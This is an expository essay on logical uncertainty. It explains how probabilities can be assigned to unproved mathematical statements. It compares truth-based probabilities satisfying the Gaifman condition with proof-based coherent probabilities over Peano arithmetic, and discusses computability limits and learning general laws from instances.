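# Logical uncertainty: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, and whether they need a semantics

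## What it means to be unsure of a mathematical statement

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already accepts. The digits of pi are the usual example. The definition of pi fixes every digit, and any laptop can run a program that produces them in order, yet nobody knows the digit in position 10¹⁰⁰ (a googol). In late 2025, the technology outlet StorageReview set a record by computing 314 trillion digits, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, according to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*. If someone asks how likely it is that the googolth digit is a 7, the natural answer is one in ten. Work on logical uncertainty tries to explain what that probability means and what rules such probabilities should obey.

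It is strange to give a probability of one in ten that the googolth digit of pi is a 7, because nothing about the digit is random. As Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, it is one particular digit, and the claim that it is a 7 is already either true or false. No theorem supplies the figure either. Eurasia Review's *Pi* reports that mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that pi is "normal", meaning that every finite block of digits turns up as often in the long run as it would in a random sequence. The evidence is good but limited; every possible block of thirteen digits appears somewhere in the first 294.4 trillion places. Never repeating does not make a decimal normal, since 0.101001000100001... never repeats and contains no 7. Even a proof of normality would not determine the googolth digit, because normality concerns frequencies over the whole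 expansion, and changing any single digit would not affect them.

A probability for an unproved mathematical statement describes the reasoner's uncertainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded the modern theory of personal probability, explained such probabilities in terms of bets. If a ticket pays $1 when the googolth digit of pi is a 7, then giving that claim a probability of one in ten means regarding ten cents as the fair price for the ticket. Someone who paid ninety cents might win, but the price would be hard to defend. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) say they would distrust the methods of a reasoner who felt almost sure of a far digit for no reason. Their principle, which they trace to the statistician Leonard Savage (1967), is that a reasoner who knows nothing bearing on a claim should go by how often similar claims are true.

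Prime numbers give another example. Yuan notes that a large number N has a probability of roughly 1/ln N of being prime before anyone has tried dividing it by anything. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230. The probability doubles to about 1 in 115 once we notice that the number is odd, and rises to about 1 in 77 once we also check that 3 does not divide it. Both revisions are sensible, and each came from a short calculation on a number that was fully known from the start.

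### Facts about the world and unfinished calculations

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer can know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. If the input came from a coin toss that the observer didn't see, the observer has to look at the coin, because thinking alone won't reveal how it landed. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has never done the calculation, thinking is enough to find the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues call the coin case empirical uncertainty and the pi case logical uncertainty, and add that real reasoners usually face a mixture.

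Logical uncertainty is always relative to what a reasoner has had the time and means to work out, since a computer can quickly do calculations that are out of reach for a person with a pencil. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski describe it as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs, or equivalently about computations.

When a coin has landed heads, it is easy to describe a world in which it landed tails, and ordinary probability theory distributes probability over such descriptions. The pi case is harder because it is much less clear what a world would be like in which the googolth digit of pi was different. Before asking whether anything can substitute for such worlds, we need a precise account of what a reasoner is unsure about, which logic provides.

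### Sentences, theories and models

The language of arithmetic has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "for all" and "there is". In this language 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The formula "there is a y with y + y = x" has a free variable, x, and is neither true nor false until somebody says which number x is. A *sentence* is a formula with no free variables, such as "for every x there is a y with y + y = x". (That one is false of the ordinary numbers, since 1 is not twice anything. A sentence need not be true.)

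A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Four of its axioms give the rules for addition and multiplication:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

Two more axioms are that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. The rest are the induction axioms, one for each formula. If 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

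A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. We can prove 1 + 1 = 2 by applying the second rule for addition to get S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), then the first to get SS0. A computer can check a proof without using the meanings of the symbols. A theory *refutes* a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation, and it is consistent when it never both proves and refutes the same sentence.

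PA can express a claim about a digit of pi, even though it has no symbols for pi or circles, because we can code programs and their steps as whole numbers. If a program computes the digits of pi, the claim that digit 10¹⁰⁰ is 7 becomes a sentence about numbers: "this program, given the input 10¹⁰⁰, stops with the output 7."

So far the symbols have no meaning. A *model* of a theory gives them meanings that make every axiom true. It consists of a collection of objects for "for all" to range over and an operation for each sign. The *standard model* of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... with ordinary addition and multiplication. The integers, including the negative ones, satisfy the four rules listed above if S means "add one". But they are not a model of PA, because 0 comes next after −1, and the axioms of PA require that 0 not come next after anything.

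The integers also give a small example of independence. A sentence is *independent* of a theory when the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The ordinary numbers and the integers are both models of the theory that has only those four rules. The sentence "0 does not come next after anything" is true in the ordinary numbers and false in the integers. Proofs preserve truth in every model, so the four rules neither prove nor refute the sentence.

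Kurt Gödel proved the converse in 1929. By his completeness theorem, every sentence that is true in all models of a theory has a proof from the theory's axioms. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls this astonishing, because there are too many models for any infinite number to count, while proofs are finite and a machine can search through them. Its proof of the theorem follows a method of Leon Henkin's, which extends a consistent set of sentences, keeping it consistent, until it decides every sentence of the language. The method then builds a model out of the symbols themselves, with each name (roughly speaking) standing for itself, and uses the extended set to settle which properties the objects have.

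A *completion* of a theory is a consistent extension that proves or refutes every sentence in the theory's language. The set of all sentences true of the natural numbers is one completion of PA.

### What arithmetic cannot prove or define

Gödel's better-known result is his first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened. It shows that if a consistent theory includes the basic facts of addition and multiplication, and a computer program could list its axioms, then some sentence of arithmetic is independent of the theory. PA is such a theory. Adding the independent sentence to PA as a new axiom produces another such theory, which has an independent sentence of its own. So although PA has completions, no program can list one.

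The standard example of a sentence independent of PA is the one that expresses PA's own consistency. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so the sentence can take the form "no number is the code of a proof in PA that 0 = 1". If the axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then so is this sentence, and PA does not prove it. PA has models in which the sentence is true and models in which it is false.

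Each sentence of arithmetic can be given a code number. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences, meaning those true in the standard model. Provability in PA, however, can be expressed by the formula "there is a number that codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x", and a program can list the sentences it applies to. By Tarski's theorem, an ideal reasoner who gave probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood would be following a rule that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and so cannot be computed.

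### Coherence and logical omniscience

It might seem that probability theory already has what is needed for more modest reasoners. Write P(A) for the probability of a sentence A, a number from 0 to 1. Yuan gives three rules for a *coherent* assignment, here taken relative to a theory such as PA:

- A trivial truth, such as 0 = 0, has probability 1.
- If the theory proves that A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
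- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

These rules seem harmless, and so do their simplest consequences. Taking A to be 0 = 0 in the last rule gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1. Now suppose the theory proves that A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the last rule gives P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Probabilities are never negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). In other words, a consequence is at least as probable as the statement it follows from.

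The trouble comes when B is a theorem. Every statement implies a theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies B, and B must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. This holds however long the shortest proof of B is, and even if no one has ever thought of B. PA proves the claim that the googolth digit of pi is a 7 if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so a coherent reasoner must give the claim probability 1 or 0, never 1/10. Philosophers use the term *logical omniscience* for the built-in assumption that the reasoner already sees every consequence of what it believes. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good (1950) with an early recognition of the problem.

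Bloom and Demski use the parity of the googolth digit to show why a reasoner can't keep the rules and ignore the breach. Suppose a reasoner gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each, and let Q be whichever of the two is false. A refutable sentence implies everything, so Q implies that the reasoner is about to win a billion dollars. By the inequality above, the probability of winning is then at least one half, which makes the expected winnings at least 500 million dollars. The reasoner therefore can't both keep the probability of one half and follow every implication.

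A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA can therefore be unsure only of sentences independent of PA. Yuan describes this as uncertainty about which of PA's models is the "true" natural numbers. Such a reasoner can still learn from new information. If it is told that PA is consistent, it rules out the models in which that is false. But it can't learn by thinking, because it is already certain of everything that follows from what it knows.

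The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which also goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti. A reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Suppose, though, that a reasoner sells a ten-cent ticket on each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi, and the correct ticket pays a dollar. The reasoner breaks even if a customer buys all ten, and loses money only if the customer buys the correct ticket without the rest. To be sure of winning, the customer has to know the digit. Logical induction, the proposal of Garrabrant and colleagues, builds on roughly this point. It protects the reasoner only against bettors whose strategies a fast program can carry out.

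### Long calculations, unproved theorems and independent sentences

Mathematicians can be unsure of a sentence for quite different reasons, and a theory of their uncertainty has to keep the reasons apart.

Sometimes a known procedure would settle a statement but would take too long to run. Examples include statements about the value of the googolth digit of pi or whether some enormous number is prime. PA proves or refutes every such statement.

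Sometimes a proof exists and nobody has found it. A program that searched through all possible proofs in order would reach it eventually, but with no useful estimate of when. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the primes are spread out, was for a long time the favourite example, and Garrabrant and colleagues open with it. It no longer serves. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. (Lean's foundations are stronger than PA, so this does not by itself show that PA proves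 the hypothesis. "Provable" always means provable in some particular theory.)

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the answer to the problem surprised nobody, since mathematicians had widely assumed it for decades. They had been confident without a proof, and they were right. But evidence short of proof can also mislead. The Mertens conjecture said that a certain running total over the whole numbers up to n always stays smaller in size than the square root of n. It had held in every case anyone had computed when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

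Confidence of this sort can come from indirect evidence. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield cites a remark by the mathematician John Morgan about the Poincaré conjecture, which gives a way to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. According to Morgan, experts had no settled view of the conjecture until William Thurston placed it inside a much broader one and found evidence for that. The evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, but a consensus formed that the Poincaré conjecture was true.

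Corfield also gives a numerical example, in which a student has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would be certain to pass this test. Suppose the student thinks there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass anyway. The total chance of passing was then 60%, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, raises the student's confidence to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. This reasoning is sensible, but it violates coherence, because the formula is either provably right or provably wrong and so should never have had a probability of 50%.

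Finally, a sentence may be independent of the theory, as PA's consistency is independent of PA. No search through PA's proofs will settle whether PA is consistent. A reasoner might accept that it is by adopting a stronger theory, but calculation from the old axioms doesn't force that decision.

An unproved theorem and an independent sentence can look alike to a mathematician, since in both cases the search for a proof or refutation has so far found nothing. No program can recognise all the independent sentences of PA, because it could then also decide what PA proves, which no program can do. For any sentence that wasn't independent, it would only need to search until it found a proof or a refutation. The normality of pi might be provable, refutable or independent of the usual axioms, and a mathematician who thinks pi is 95% likely to be normal has to hold that opinion without knowing which.

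### Truth in a structure, or only proof

A mathematician who is 95% sure that pi is normal may well say that 95% is the probability that pi really is normal. A more cautious one might call it only a guess about which proofs will be found. For long calculations and unproved theorems, the two interpretations differ little. Whatever Peano arithmetic (PA) proves is true in all its models, so a belief that agrees with PA's proofs is true in whichever model one has in mind.

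Semantic and syntactic accounts of belief treat independent sentences differently, as the consistency of PA shows. For each particular number, PA can prove that it is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, but PA does not prove the general sentence that no number is. Someone who thinks this sentence is about the ordinary numbers will say that the instances cover all of them, so anyone certain of every instance should be certain of the general sentence. The logician Haim Gaifman turned this idea into a condition on probabilities. A *semantic account* works this way, constraining probabilities by truth in a model or a class of models. It has to specify which models, and the axioms of PA alone cannot pick out the intended one. A *syntactic account* uses only the form of sentences and what is provable. On such an account, the instances are infinitely many theorems, and the general sentence is one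 more string of symbols that PA has neither proved nor refuted. Is a reasoner who knows all this and gives the general sentence a probability of one half making a mistake?

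## Probabilities defined by truth and probabilities defined by proof

The reasoner who gives PA's consistency a probability of one half violates the Gaifman condition but satisfies the rules of coherence. The two standards come from two ways of defining a probability on sentences, one in terms of truth and the other in terms of proof. The definitions look almost alike but differ greatly in what a program could compute.

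Both kinds of probability grew out of work on evidence in science. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted a logic in which observations would give a hypothesis a definite degree of support. According to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982), Carnap's language had names for individuals, finitely many one-place predicates (such as "is red") and no quantifiers, so it could not express general laws. Hilary Putnam later made two demands on any such system, which *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) takes as its starting point. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should contain at least arithmetic. The probabilities should also be accessible. Putnam compared a system of inductive logic to the design of a "learning machine", so ideally a program could compute them.

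### Truth in every admitted world

Gaifman (*Concerning measures in first order calculi*, 1964) assigned arbitrary probabilities to the sentences of a full first-order language, including those with quantifiers. Scott and Krauss (*Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas*, 1966) extended the idea to infinitely long formulas and named the Gaifman condition. Howson (*Can logic be combined with probability?*, 2009) describes the result as a model theory for probability, with semantic definitions of consistency and consequence like those of ordinary logic.

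Gaifman and Snir's version matters most for arithmetic. They start from the language of arithmetic and add symbols for empirical matters. Suppose we add one predicate, H, and read H(n) as "toss n of a certain coin lands heads". A *world* specifies which tosses land heads. There are infinitely many worlds, but they all contain the same numbers 0, 1, 2, ... with the same addition and multiplication, and differ only in how the coin lands.

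A probability, in their sense, obeys four rules. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds have the same probability. A sentence that is true in every world has probability 1. If A and B are never true in the same world, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). The fourth rule is the Gaifman condition:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n))

The rule for existential sentences sets the probability that some number has property F equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has it. The limit always exists because adding a number to the list never lowers this probability, which can't exceed 1. Applying the rule to "not F" shows that the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probability that 0, 1, ..., n all have it.

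For a fair coin, the chance of at least one head in tosses 0 to n is 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. This tends to 1 as n grows, so "some toss lands heads" must have probability 1, and "every toss lands heads" must have probability 0. Gaifman and Snir prove that, in general, once we fix the probabilities of finite combinations such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 lands tails", the four rules determine the probability of every other sentence, however many quantifiers it has.

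This scheme cannot represent doubt about mathematics. The worlds agree about numbers, so a sentence of pure arithmetic is either true in all of them or false in all of them, and its probability is 1 or 0. That suits Gaifman and Snir, who want to study how someone learns about coins and other empirical matters.

### Putting proof in the place of truth

The proof-based definition keeps the form of these rules but replaces "true in every world" with "provable". Mercier and colleagues state it for PA with added empirical symbols, but plain PA is enough here.

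| | Defined by truth | Defined by proof |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences have probability 1 | At least those true in every admitted world | At least those that PA proves |
| When P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | When no admitted world makes both A and B true | When PA proves that A and B are not both true |
| Quantified sentences | The Gaifman condition | No separate rule |

The right-hand column defines the coherent probabilities of the previous section. The LessWrong post *No good logical conditional probability* gives an equivalent definition, in which the probabilities of the sentences on a finite list add up to 1 whenever the theory proves that exactly one of them is true.

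Without the Gaifman condition, the probability of a quantified sentence can differ from the limit set by its instances. For every n, PA proves that "F(0) or ... or F(n)" implies "some number has F", so the second sentence is at least as probable as the first. Its probability can't be below the limit of the first sentence's probability as n grows, but nothing on the right-hand side of the table prevents it from being higher.

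*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of how a general sentence can be less probable than all its instances together. The example adds a second row of objects, ..., −2\*, −1\*, 0\*, 1\*, 2\*, ..., to the ordinary numbers. Each object in this row has a next one, and the row has no first or last object. The names 0, S0, SS0, ... refer only to the ordinary numbers, so the objects in the second row have no names. If a predicate B holds of everything except one object in the second row, then every instance B(0), B(1), B(2), ... is true, but "everything has B" is false. A reasoner who was sure that this structure was the actual one would give each instance probability 1 and the general sentence probability 0.

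That structure interprets only "the next number after", but PA also has non-standard models, which contain extra numbers that no numeral names. The statement that PA is consistent is false in some of these models, because one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1".

### The Gaifman condition over Peano arithmetic

Suppose a reasoner accepts the proof-based rules and the Gaifman condition, without ruling out any models in advance. Mercier and colleagues prove that the reasoner must then assign probability 1 to every arithmetic sentence that is true in the standard model and 0 to every one that is false in it. (Their statement of the theorem has a product in the additivity rule where there should be a sum.) The proof is by induction on the number of times a sentence switches between "some" and "every".

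1. Some sentences need only a finite calculation, like "17 is prime". PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence already gives them probability 1 or 0.

2. Next come sentences of the form "some number has F", where a finite calculation can check whether any given number has F. If the sentence is true, some particular number has F, say 12. PA proves F(12), and therefore proves the sentence, which has probability 1. If the sentence is false, PA refutes F(0), F(1) and every other instance. Then "F(0) or ... or F(n)" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition the sentence has probability 0 too.

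3. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F". Its probability is 1 minus the probability of that sentence, which step 2 has settled.

4. Now suppose F contains a quantifier of its own, as in "some x is such that, for every y, R(x, y)". For each particular x, step 3 has already given "for every y, R(x, y)" the probability 1 or 0 according to its truth. If the whole sentence is true, one of its instances has probability 1, and the sentence follows from that instance. If it is false, every instance has probability 0. So does every finite list of them joined by "or", and the limit is 0 again.

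Taking negations as in step 3 covers sentences that begin "for every x there is a y", such as "for every x there is a pair of primes above x that differ by 2". We can then repeat step 4 with one more switch of quantifier, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a finite string of quantifiers followed by a property we can check by calculation, so the induction covers them all.

The argument first requires the Gaifman condition in the false case of step 2. Mercier and colleagues treat this case briefly, relying on the fact that PA proves every true sentence of this form. That covers the true sentences, but PA can't refute all the false ones. For example, if PA is consistent, "Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" is false, but PA doesn't refute it. Only the Gaifman condition forces its probability to be 0.

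These are the probabilities of the ideal reasoner who knows every truth of arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines them. Nor can a formula define approximations to them of every precision. Suppose a formula gave, for every sentence and every n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability. Then we could write another formula, "for every n, the nth fraction for the sentence with code x lies within 1/2ⁿ of 1". It would hold of exactly the codes of sentences with probability 1, which are the true sentences, and Tarski's theorem rules out such a formula.

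Undefinability in arithmetic is a much stronger condition than uncomputability. Every limit-computable function is definable in arithmetic, and so are limits of those functions, limits of those limits, and so on for any finite number of steps. A probability that satisfies the Gaifman condition over PA is not definable in arithmetic, so no finite number of repeated limits of computable functions can produce it.

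Gaifman and Snir knew that their own probabilities aren't definable in arithmetic, for the same reason, so they measured complexity differently. A probability's values on finite combinations of empirical facts determine all its other values, so they call a probability definable when its values on those combinations are definable in arithmetic. A fair coin is as simple as possible by this measure. Mercier and colleagues object that the combinations contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the measure leaves out the rich language that Putnam wanted. Gaifman and Snir's measure seems reasonable to me for a scientist studying a coin, but only if somebody else supplies the arithmetic.

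A reasoner who is unsure about arithmetic gets no help from it, because it leaves the hard part unmeasured.

### Fixing the numbers in advance

The induction shows from PA and the Gaifman condition that the numbers are standard, without assuming this at the start. Mercier and colleagues also argue the converse, that anyone who admits only worlds built on the standard numbers has already accepted the condition.

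For pure arithmetic this is plainly right. Only one world is left, so every sentence has probability 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is false. "Some number has F" is true in that world exactly when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2), ... is true. In that case "F(0) or ... or F(n)" is true for every n from some point on, and otherwise it is false for every n, so the two sides of the condition agree.

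With a coin in the language there are many worlds, and the argument needs a further assumption, *countable additivity*, which extends the addition rule from two exclusive possibilities to an infinite list of them. The worlds where some toss lands heads divide into those where the first head comes at toss 0, those where it comes at toss 1, and so on. If the probabilities of these cases add up to the probability that some toss lands heads, the Gaifman condition follows. Mercier and colleagues take countable additivity from a lemma that Gaifman and Snir prove only for probabilities that already satisfy the condition.

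The assumption is needed, as a lottery with one ticket for every whole number shows. In world n, only ticket n wins. Every sentence that is true in all but finitely many of these worlds gets probability 1, and every sentence that is true in only finitely many gets probability 0. A standard device called an ultrafilter assigns 1 or 0 to the remaining sentences without breaking the addition rule for pairs. "Some ticket wins" is true in every world, so it has probability 1. "One of tickets 0 to n wins" is true in only n + 1 worlds, so it has probability 0 for every n. The Gaifman condition therefore fails, even though all these worlds contain just the ordinary numbers.

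### What a program can do with the proof-based rules

Without the Gaifman condition, probabilities can again be defined in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues build such a probability assignment from a completion of PA, using an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. They list all the sentences of arithmetic in some order, start with the axioms of PA, and go down the list. If the theory built so far refutes a sentence, they add its negation, and otherwise they add the sentence. The theory stays consistent at every step, and the completed theory decides every sentence. Giving probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the rest satisfies both proof-based rules.

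No program can follow these instructions literally, because no program can tell in general whether a theory refutes a sentence. But a program can assume at first that there is no refutation, search for one, and revise its choices whenever it finds one. Revising the choice for an early sentence may change the choices made after it, but the first ten sentences can force at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 revisions. After the last revision, the choices for those sentences stay correct. The probability is therefore limit-computable, although nobody can compute how long to wait for the last revision.

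A probability with only the values 1 and 0 isn't much use for expressing doubt, but we can take a weighted average of several. We can run the procedure once with PA's consistency first on the list and once with its negation first, and give each resulting completion a weight of one half. PA's consistency then has probability 1/2, as the reasoner at the start of this section wanted. The claim that the googolth digit of pi is a 7 still has probability 1 or 0, as it does under any coherent assignment.

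No construction can give a computable probability that obeys the proof-based rules. Mercier and colleagues prove this by using such a probability to build a completion. The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems is not enough to prove it, because some sentences that are not theorems may also have probability 1, so checking for probability 1 may not identify the theorems.

If a program could compute the probabilities to any accuracy, it could be used to list a completion of PA, which the incompleteness theorem rules out. The program would start with the first sentence on the list, A. Since P(A) + P(not A) = 1, at least one of the two is positive. The program would compute both more and more accurately until one was certain to be above 0, and keep that sentence. Suppose it kept A. If the second sentence is B, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to P(A),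 so at least one of them is positive, and a long enough calculation will find it. Repeating this step for each later sentence gives an endless list of choices, and the choices made up to any point have positive probability together. PA can't refute them, because a refutable combination has probability 0, so the whole list of choices is a completion of PA.

One-sided estimates don't help. If a program could produce increasing lower bounds that converge to each probability, it could also produce upper bounds, because a lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A). It could then compute P(A) to any precision. The proof-based rules don't allow computable probabilities, so limit-computability is the best they allow.

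Mercier and colleagues think this falls short of what Putnam asked for. Statisticians often rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast the convergence is. Here they would know nothing about it, and at any finite stage the current guess may be far from its final value in either direction. This is a fair objection to the limiting probability, but it leaves open whether the guesses made along the way could be sensible. The definition alone doesn't ensure that they are, since the guesses can be unreasonable for any finite number of steps and still have a coherent limit. Logical induction tries to do better by placing requirements on the guesses themselves. Mercier and colleagues instead suggest no longer requiring certainty about every theorem, and asking only that someone who has learned A, and learned that A implies B, should conclude B. Gaifman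 had taken a related approach in 2004.

### Probabilities as weights on completions

The mixture of two completions is a special case of a more general construction. A total weight of 1 is distributed over the completions of PA in any way, and P(A) is the total weight of the completions that contain A. Theorems belong to every completion, so they have probability 1. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, no completion contains both, so the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Mercier and colleagues also prove the converse, that every probability obeying the proof-based rules comes from exactly one such distribution.

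The converse needs countable additivity because there are infinitely many completions, while the proof-based rules mention only pairs of sentences. Countable additivity still follows, because proofs are finite. Suppose no completion contains all of the sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, .... Then PA together with these sentences is inconsistent, and the proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of them. So some finite part of the list is impossible and has probability 0. The finite parts therefore can't all keep a fixed positive probability while the whole list is impossible, as they did in the lottery. That was possible in the lottery only because the worlds were limited to the ordinary numbers. Without that limit, there would also be a world in which an unnamed ticket wins, and that world would receive the probability.

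Each model of PA determines a completion, the set of sentences true in it, and by Gödel's completeness theorem each completion comes from some model. So the proof-based definition can also be described in terms of models. It allows weight on the completion determined by any model of PA, including non-standard ones, while the truth-based definition allows weight only on the completion determined by the standard model.

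Hutter and colleagues prove a general result of the same kind for a more expressive logic, one that can also quantify over properties and functions. They call an interpretation of a language *separating* if named objects are enough to tell its properties and functions apart. In particular, if any object lacks a property that the language can express, some named object lacks it. The structure with a second row of numbers isn't separating, because the only exception to B has no name. Hutter and colleagues show that a probability satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives no weight to interpretations that aren't separating. The condition, which looks like a rule about limits, therefore rules out interpretations in which every exception to some expressible property is unnamed.

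### Open-mindedness and learning from instances

Whether that ban is reasonable depends partly on what else we want from a probability. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0, because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. To avoid this, a reasoner might give a positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, that is, every sentence true in some model. Hutter and colleagues show that this conflicts with the Gaifman condition.

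*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* gives an example in which the Gaifman condition forces a satisfiable sentence to have probability 0. The language has only one name, a, and one predicate, p, and the sentence is "a has p, and something lacks p". It is satisfiable because there could be two objects, a with the property and another without it. But the second object would have no name, and under the Gaifman condition the sentence's probability depends only on its named instances. The only such instance is "a has p and a lacks p", which is a contradiction and so has probability 0.

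The sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of Peano arithmetic (PA), so someone who wants to allow for all of those models should give it positive probability. The Gaifman condition requires its probability to be 0. That is right if the semantics admits only the standard natural numbers, but it looks dogmatic to someone reasoning only from PA's axioms.

Hutter and colleagues recommend a compromise, which gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. This is compatible with the Gaifman condition. List the sentences that have such models, choose a separating model for each, and give the chosen models the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with 1/(i(i + 1)) for the ith. The weights add up to 1. (In a language that contains arithmetic no program could carry this out, because choosing the models would require knowing which sentences have one.)

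What the Gaifman condition buys is the ability to learn general laws from their instances. If a reasoner has checked that 0, 1, ..., n all have F, the conditional probability that every number has F is

P(every number has F) / P(0, 1, ..., n all have F)

This ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator converges to it. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.5 to a coin being two-headed and 0.5 to it being fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability that every toss lands heads has risen from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/1,024), or about 99.9%, and further heads bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

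Now suppose the reasoner still gives probability one half to the two-headed coin, but gives a quarter to the fair coin and a quarter to a non-standard possibility, in which every toss with an ordinary number lands heads and some unnamed toss lands tails. As heads accumulate, the probability of the fair coin falls towards zero, but the heads are no evidence against the non-standard possibility. The probability that every toss lands heads therefore rises only towards 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Hutter and colleagues prove that a probability can learn every general law that has a separating model exactly when it satisfies both the Gaifman condition and their weaker form of open-mindedness. Learning a law here means approaching certainty in it as its instances accumulate.

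### Asking for only part of the condition

A reasoner could keep some of the benefit of learning from instances, with fewer of the drawbacks, by applying the Gaifman condition only when a finite calculation can check whether a number has F, as with "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". The reasoner would eventually believe every true sentence with a single "for every" in front of a checkable property, but could remain unsure of sentences with more complicated strings of quantifiers.

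In July 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski investigated this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. MIRI's *New report* (2014) gives their result. If a computable sequence of probabilities converges to certainty on all these true sentences and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences at the next level of complexity, which have the form "for every x there is a y".

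A sentence that refers to its own probability shows how this can happen. We can use the technique behind Gödel's theorem to write a sentence G that is true exactly when, for every positive fraction q and every stage of the calculation, there is a later stage at which the guess for G is at most q. Suppose G is false. Then from some stage on, the guesses for G stay above some positive q. That fact is a true sentence with a single "for every", so the reasoner comes to believe it. But it implies that G is false, so the guesses for G must fall to 0, which contradicts their staying above q. G is therefore true, so the guesses for it fall as close to 0 as we like, again and again, and if they have a limit, it is 0.

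Requiring the guesses to converge on every sentence makes the problem worse, as a variation on the argument shows. Let K be a sentence that is true exactly when the guesses for K begin to stay below 3/4 strictly earlier than they begin to stay above 1/4. Guesses that converge must eventually do at least one of these things. If they begin to stay below 3/4 first, that fact is a true sentence with a single "for every", and PA can derive K from it, so the guesses for K must climb to 1, which contradicts their staying below 3/4. Otherwise, PA can derive "not K" from the fact that the guesses stay above 1/4, so they must sink to 0, which is again a contradiction.

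So no coherent, limit-computable probability gives certainty to every true sentence of even the simplest general kind, those of the form "every number has F" where each instance is provable. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs are coherent and limit-computable, so they assign probability less than 1 to some of these true sentences.

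## Probability functions that assume no logic or meaning

The truth-based rules of probability need a set of worlds, and the proof-based rules need a theory and a notion of proof. Both take logic as given and add probabilities to it. Another tradition starts with conditions on the probabilities alone, without saying what the sentences mean or which follow from which, and tries to recover logic from those conditions.

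The tradition begins with an axiom system that the philosopher Karl Popper presented in the appendices he added to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). The standard theory of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, assigns probabilities to sets and so assumes the laws of sets. Popper wanted a system whose elements could be sets, sentences or anything else that obeyed the axioms.

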